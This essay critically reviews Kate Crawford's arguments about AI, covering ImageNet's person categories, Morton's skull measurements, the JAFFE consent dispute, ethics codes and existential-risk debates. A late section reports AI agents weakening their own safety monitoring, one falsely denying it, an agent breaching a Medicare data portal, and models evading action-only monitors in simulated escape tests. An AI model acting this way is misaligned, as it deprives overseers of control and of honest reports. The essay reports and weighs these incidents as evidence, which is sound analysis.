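Crawford's "Data" and "Classification" chapters turn from the workers to what they labeled. Her main example is ImageNet, a collection of pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford presented in 2009 and that drove much of the next decade's progress in image recognition. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, describe how its creators built it:

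1. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy (a coffee table is a table).
2. They searched the web for pictures of each noun, using several search engines and several languages. Only about 10% of the results were accurate.
3. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to look at the candidates for one noun at a time and click on those that matched. A picture went in when enough workers agreed.

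The full collection had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen report that workers sorted an average of 50 images a minute. The pair found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". Other categories included "debtor", "hypocrite" and a range of racist and sexist slurs.

Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, attributes the results to the prejudices of the low-paid workers. That seems unfair, because the workers chose among pictures, but the researchers had decided to look for pictures of hypocrites. The word "hypocrite" belongs in a dictionary, but nobody seems to have asked whether a photograph could show that someone is one.

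In September 2019 Paglen and Crawford released ImageNet Roulette, an app that labeled people's selfies using a model trained only on ImageNet's person categories. It labeled one white journalist a "pipe smoker", while people of color reported that it labeled them with racist slurs. Days later the ImageNet team said it would remove 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories, along with 600,040 images, about half of its pictures of people. Twelve graduate students had judged 438 of the removed categories offensive in any context and 1,155 offensive in some.

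Yang and colleagues say they began cleaning up ImageNet on September 1, 2018, a year before the art project's app, ImageNet Roulette, spread. Wired (2019) also reported that the team had taken most of ImageNet offline in January 2019, leaving only the images used in its annual competition. ImageNet Roulette therefore did not start the cleanup, although the headline on Ruiz's article credits it with doing so and the order of events in Crawford's book suggests the same. The app did make the problem famous, and it may have hurried the announcement.

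### Whether better data would help

Crawford infers from ImageNet that better data cannot fix a wrong scheme of categories. Deleting slurs or balancing the pictures by age and skin color leaves in place the assumption that a photograph can reveal what kind of person someone is. She is plainly right about many of the categories, since adding more photographs of debtors would not make it possible to tell from a picture whether someone is in debt.

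Yang and colleagues largely agree. They warn that calling a label "safe" means only that it is not offensive in itself, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible or unethical. Of the 1,239 categories left after the first cut, they judged only 158 to be visual and recommended using no others, which would discard 94% of the original list. ImageNet eventually removed 2,702 categories, leaving 130. Crawford mentions the first cut but not the recommendation to keep only 158, and complains that the researchers still support classifying people from photographs, which they do for categories such as scuba diver. Her claim that ImageNet has "no neutral categories" is much less convincing there, because anyone can see a mask and an air tank, even if the selection of divers is skewed.

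Most researchers used the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's competition, and according to Yang and colleagues only three of those were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen concede that ImageNet was typically used to recognize objects. The insults that went viral came from a model built for an art project. They show what a model trained on these labels could produce, but they are not evidence that any company's product did the same.

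Two other cases supply some of the missing evidence. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* recounts that MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, another collection based on WordNet, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and sexist labels in it, so ImageNet was not the only dataset with this problem. Crawford also describes a hiring tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women", and kept favoring men after engineers removed explicit references to gender. Recruiters had used that tool, but it had learned from ten years of mostly male hires, so it is a better example of bad data than of bad categories.

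### Morton's skulls

Crawford's historical model for her argument is Samuel Morton, a 19th-century American physician who ranked races by skull volume. She writes that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, "and many others since, has reweighed the skulls" and found Morton's errors. Gould did not reweigh the skulls but recalculated Morton's published tables. Morton had measured the skulls' volume rather than their weight, first with seed and later with lead shot.

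Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured about 300 of Morton's skulls. They found few serious errors in his figures, and those errors did not favor his racial views. Weisberg (2014), in *Remeasuring Man*, replied that this missed Gould's main point, because Gould had accepted the measurements made with shot and suspected bias in the earlier ones made with seed. Mitchell (2018), in *The Fault in His Seeds*, checked the seed measurements against Morton's handwritten notes and found no racial bias in them either. Mitchell argued that the bias lay in Morton's conclusions, and pointed out that the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had taken similar measurements and used them to argue for racial equality.

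Crawford cites Mitchell's article for her sentence about reweighing, which is odd, since the article contradicts Gould on the measurements. But Mitchell's correction helps her argument. If Morton measured skulls fairly accurately and still reached racist conclusions, then accurate data did nothing to fix his scheme, which is what she wants to show. If prejudice had corrupted his numbers, as Gould claimed, better measurement might have helped.

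### The women in the gallery

The psychologist Michael Lyons accuses Crawford and Paglen of using people's pictures without their consent, a practice they criticize. In 1996 he and two colleagues photographed ten Japanese women posing facial expressions for a collection known as JAFFE. The women had agreed to the use of the pictures in non-commercial scientific research. Crawford and Paglen showed more than a hundred of them at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, and some also appeared at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant.

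Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, reports that photographs of the exhibits spread through social media and the press. One that clearly showed a woman's face went on sale at Getty Images, and she was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her about it. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognized themselves in the exhibition could have their picture removed, which gave them "a sense of agency" they would not normally have. Lyons answers that consent has to come first. His objection is hard to dispute, especially as the women had no reason to know that their faces were on a wall in Milan.

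In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) adds that Crawford and Paglen wrongly described JAFFE as a collection made to teach machines to recognize emotions. He and his colleagues made it to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. In November 2021 the journal *AI & Society* published Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI*. According to the correction, the editor removed a figure because of copyright and consent concerns, and also removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose. The sentence is still in the essay's web version.

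Lyons has a stake in this as one of JAFFE's creators, and he acknowledges that other researchers later used it widely as a training set, starting with a project he joined himself. The hypocrisy he alleges doesn't make ImageNet's labels any better, but it damages Crawford's standing to lecture others about consent. She and Paglen could have avoided the harm by covering the faces in the gallery, as they did in the ImageNet pictures that illustrate their essay.

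JAFFE also supports Crawford's "Affect" chapter, which disputes that software can read emotions from faces. Lyons reports that 82% of Japanese participants recognized one woman's angry pose as anger, compared with 34% of Americans, and a posed expression need not match what the person feels. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not extend to police or border guards, who matter most in Crawford's "State" chapter. There she describes drone strikes that relied on phone metadata, and Palantir software that helps American immigration police find people to deport. AI serves the powerful in these cases because a government bought it for that purpose, but they are weak evidence about whom a translation program or a medical scanner serves.

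### Language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, with no list of 2,832 kinds of person for a critic to read, so researchers have to test the models' behavior instead. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, examined eight models that developers had trained to avoid stereotypes. They asked the models to pair words with social groups and to make small decisions, such as which of two people should get which job. The models showed stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health, even though they seemed unbiased on standard tests.

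This supports Crawford's warning that removing offensive output leaves much of the problem in place. It is weaker evidence for her claim about categories, because the associations probably came from the models' training text and not from a scheme that someone had drawn up. Her argument applies better to a later stage of training, when companies tell data workers what counts as a harmful or helpful answer. Those instructions are a scheme of categories, and outsiders seldom see them in full.

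The audit also raises a difficulty for Crawford, because Bai and colleagues could find racial bias only by sorting names and words by race. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose work Crawford calls groundbreaking, had to classify faces by skin type and gender to show that commercial systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. A general objection to classifying people would rule out these studies too. Yang and colleagues found a workable compromise. They collected labels for gender, skin color and age to balance ImageNet's pictures, but decided not to publish the labels for individual people.

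Crawford's 2025 essay also predicts that models will degrade as they are trained on their own output. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed this effect when each model was trained mostly on the previous one's text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that keeping the original human data and adding the generated text to it avoided the collapse. Developers now train models on a great deal of machine-written material, and their models were far more capable in 2026 than when she made the prediction.

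## Ethics codes and existential risk: arguments and experiments

Technology companies answered many complaints about labor, bias and surveillance with ethics principles. In the conclusion of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford reports that Europe alone had 128 sets of these principles in 2019, and she explains why she expects little from them. Rich countries produced most of them, with hardly any input from Africa, South America or Central Asia, or from the people AI harms most. The drafters seldom explained how to put the principles into practice, and the public can rarely enforce them. AI also lacks professional bodies like those that discipline doctors and lawyers. A company can therefore decide for itself what counts as ethical, while its shareholders press it to put profit first.

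Critics call it ethics-washing when a company uses ethics principles or boards to look responsible while avoiding binding limits. Crawford takes a milder view, telling the *Guardian* that ethics are "necessary, but not sufficient" in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Kate Crawford*. She finds it more useful to ask who benefits from a system, whom it harms, and whether it gives more power to people who already have it.

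### A promise that Google deleted

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. The company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But in February 2025 Google deleted the promise, citing global competition over AI, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

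Formal authority may not be enough either. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a review of Crawford's conclusion, cites the episode as evidence that companies cannot regulate themselves. The episode also supports her emphasis on power, since the board had legal authority but the company depended on its investors' money and its engineers' work.

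Defenders of ethics codes reply that a code can be a first step toward law. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines that called for human oversight, transparency and fairness. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the result ethics-washing because the group had dropped the "red lines" he wanted against autonomous weapons and against governments scoring their citizens. In 2024 the European Union's AI Act made human oversight and transparency compulsory for high-risk systems and banned social scoring, but it does not cover military AI. In 2025 California required developers of the largest models to publish and follow safety frameworks, as several had already done voluntarily.

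Legislators cited the guidelines, so the guidelines had some influence, though Europe might have passed its law without them. Crawford could fairly answer that the limits became binding only when a legislature acted.

### Refusal

Crawford is less clear about what should replace voluntary codes. In the *Guardian* interview she asked for "much stronger regulatory regimes" and more care over training sets. In the book she calls stronger privacy laws and ethics boards "partial and incomplete", because they take the technology for granted and make everything else adapt to it. In *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (2021), she told MIT Technology Review that the technology sector had looked for solutions first in engineering and then in regulation, and also needed to look to civil society.

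Crawford wants a "politics of refusal", in which people ask why anyone should use AI for a task before asking how. Her examples are places that banned facial recognition or dismantled predictive policing, and protests against algorithms that grade students. She rejects the idea of democratizing AI, which she compares to democratizing weapons manufacturing for the sake of peace.

The HASTAC review objects that Crawford dismisses other uses of AI too quickly and calls for movements to unite without a program for uniting them. Both objections seem right. The weapons comparison assumes that AI's harms are built into it, which is what she needs to show. Refusal is also less separate from regulation than she suggests, because San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition was a law.

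### From "distraction" to agents

Crawford objected to talk of superintelligence two years before she and Joler drew the Echo map. In her June 2016 *New York Times* article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she called such worries a "distraction from the very real problems" of AI, such as discrimination. She complained that warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, she added that the loudest voices belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". That may explain who worries about superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they are right. In October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

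Ten years later, at a telecoms congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Crawford talked instead about agents, including agents on the battlefield (Ahmed, 2026, *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*). She called them "statistical probability at scale" and completely unlike human intelligence. She also asked how people could track what agents do, and criticized a "shell game" in which designer, deployer, client and user each deny responsibility. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI ask much the same question about tracking, though Ahmed does not report Crawford making the connection.

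### Metaphysical twins

Crawford makes this argument most fully in *Atlas of AI*. Utopians treat AI as the solution to every problem, and dystopians treat it as the greatest peril. She calls these views "metaphysical twins" and argues that both locate power in the technology itself and leave out the companies and governments that pay for it. As a result, she argues, people overlook those AI already harms.

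Crawford and the historian Alex Campolo call the attitude behind both views "enchanted determinism". People with this attitude see AI as both enchanted (beyond understanding) and deterministic (certain in its predictions). Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, encourages this because even its engineers often cannot explain a network's results. The system then seems too complex to regulate and too powerful to refuse, which benefits its sellers.

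This describes well how a vendor might sell crime predictions to a police department, but it fits fears of superintelligence much less well. People with those fears agree that engineers cannot explain the networks, but they conclude that nobody can be sure what the networks will do, which is the opposite of predictive certainty. Many of them also want governments to step in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is among the most dystopian books in this literature, want an international ban on building superintelligence, which is a politics of refusal on a larger scale than any of Crawford's examples.

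The argument for existential risk also does not have to locate power in the machine. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose speech in New Delhi was reported by Fortune (2026), believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that none can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief. In this account, power lies with markets, and the reasoning is close to Crawford's own point about shareholders and ethics. Russell's argument also requires the premise that companies may build systems they cannot control, a claim that people can test.

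Crawford's criticism does apply to warnings that leave out the companies. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it, a view compatible with Russell's worry.

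### Testing the claim of distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the last step of the argument on the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with opening text about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

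The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
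| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

So the headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm without reliably making them less worried about anything else. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential harm. Only the drop of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June study. "Do not distract" is a little strong for this evidence. The paper's text makes the more careful claim that there is no consistent evidence that the headlines distract.

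Hoes and Gilardi cite Crawford and Calo's article as an early source of the worry about distraction, but that article was about researchers, and Crawford's complaint in the *Times* was partly about money. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with limited time has to choose among them. Testing for distraction in such institutions would require tracking grants, staff and legislative time over several years.

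In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This is the kind of loss Crawford feared, although the government's priorities were crime and national security more than extinction. European Union lawmakers, by contrast, added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models to a bill that already dealt with discrimination and surveillance, and passed both together.

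### Neither artificial nor intelligent

Crawford's best-known claim is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". In her introduction, she follows it with a list of what AI is made from, including fuel, labor and infrastructure. "Artificial" is an odd word to deny, since it means made by people, and she goes on to describe something people make. Her target is the marketing image of AI as immaterial.

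The point about hidden labor still holds. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) describes engineers whose humanoid robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. Its eventual success became one second of a demonstration video. AI-produced mathematics also involves hidden work. An Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it for *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The model had also learned from mathematics that people had written.

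But AI can depend on people and materials and still be intelligent, as Conversational Leadership's *AI is neither artificial nor intelligent* argues. A mathematician also depends on food and many years of teaching.

Mathematical results from 2026 count against the denial of ability. Crawford explains AlphaGo's victories as "statistical analysis at scale", because the program could play and analyze far more games than any person. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*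 (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI.

We can still call all this statistics, since developers train the models by statistical methods, but we can no longer infer much from that label about what the models can do. Crawford made a narrower claim when she told Simonite, in *AI Is Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, that AI is not intelligent "in any kind of human intelligence way". That may well be true, but it is no reason to worry less about superintelligence, because a system can be dangerous without thinking like a person.

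In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the name "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since 1956 and covers unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to chatbots. Her argument is a useful warning against crediting one program with another's success, but it is not evidence against the ability of a particular model that has proved a theorem.

### Is loss of control still speculative?

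*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) examined the usual argument for existential risk, which runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and found that the phenomena it requires had not been observed. A year later, the last step looks less hypothetical. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of them then falsely denied it, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

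The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests showing that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that overseers rely on to see what they are doing. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

These two kinds of evidence have opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's agents acted without being told to misbehave, but the known damage was small (Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor), and 19 cases that a company chose to publish cannot show how often such behavior occurs. The institute's models showed a more worrying skill, but they were following instructions. Nobody has observed a system with both the tendency and the ability to escape human control permanently. Human extinction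 therefore remains a forecast, although temporary loss of control over an agent has been documented. That forecast can still deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The same incidents also support Crawford's emphasis on companies. OpenAI built the agents and decided what they could reach, and the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September. Calling an agent "rogue" can obscure these decisions, which is what she means by accountability laundering. But a company can be responsible for releasing a system that it cannot control.

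Some critics go further and treat the warnings as a sales tactic. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes promises of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, as central to how companies attract investment. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket*, published the day Anthropic went public in November 2026, accuses the industry of holding people for ransom as opposition to data centers grows. Investors probably do pay more for a company that claims to be changing the world. That is a reason to check the company's claims, but a warning can be both profitable and true, and it would be strange to advertise an AI agent by saying that it lies about switching off its monitoring.

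### Risks that build up

Some writers treat present harms and existential risk as one subject. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken societies until a shock they could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh does not estimate the probability of this second scenario, and societies have often recovered from severe damage. But the scenario does not require superintelligence, and Crawford's book discusses several of the harms it involves. If it is right, limiting surveillance is also a way to reduce existential risk.

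The combination has also reached politics. Senator Bernie Sanders, better known for campaigning on wages and inequality, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" in 2026. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) saw this as a descent into "doomerism".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is closer still to Crawford's concern with power. It argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need those people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, people lose their leverage, even if no machine rebels. AI's dependence on miners, labelers and warehouse staff gives those workers at least some bargaining power, and the danger the paper describes grows as that dependence shrinks.
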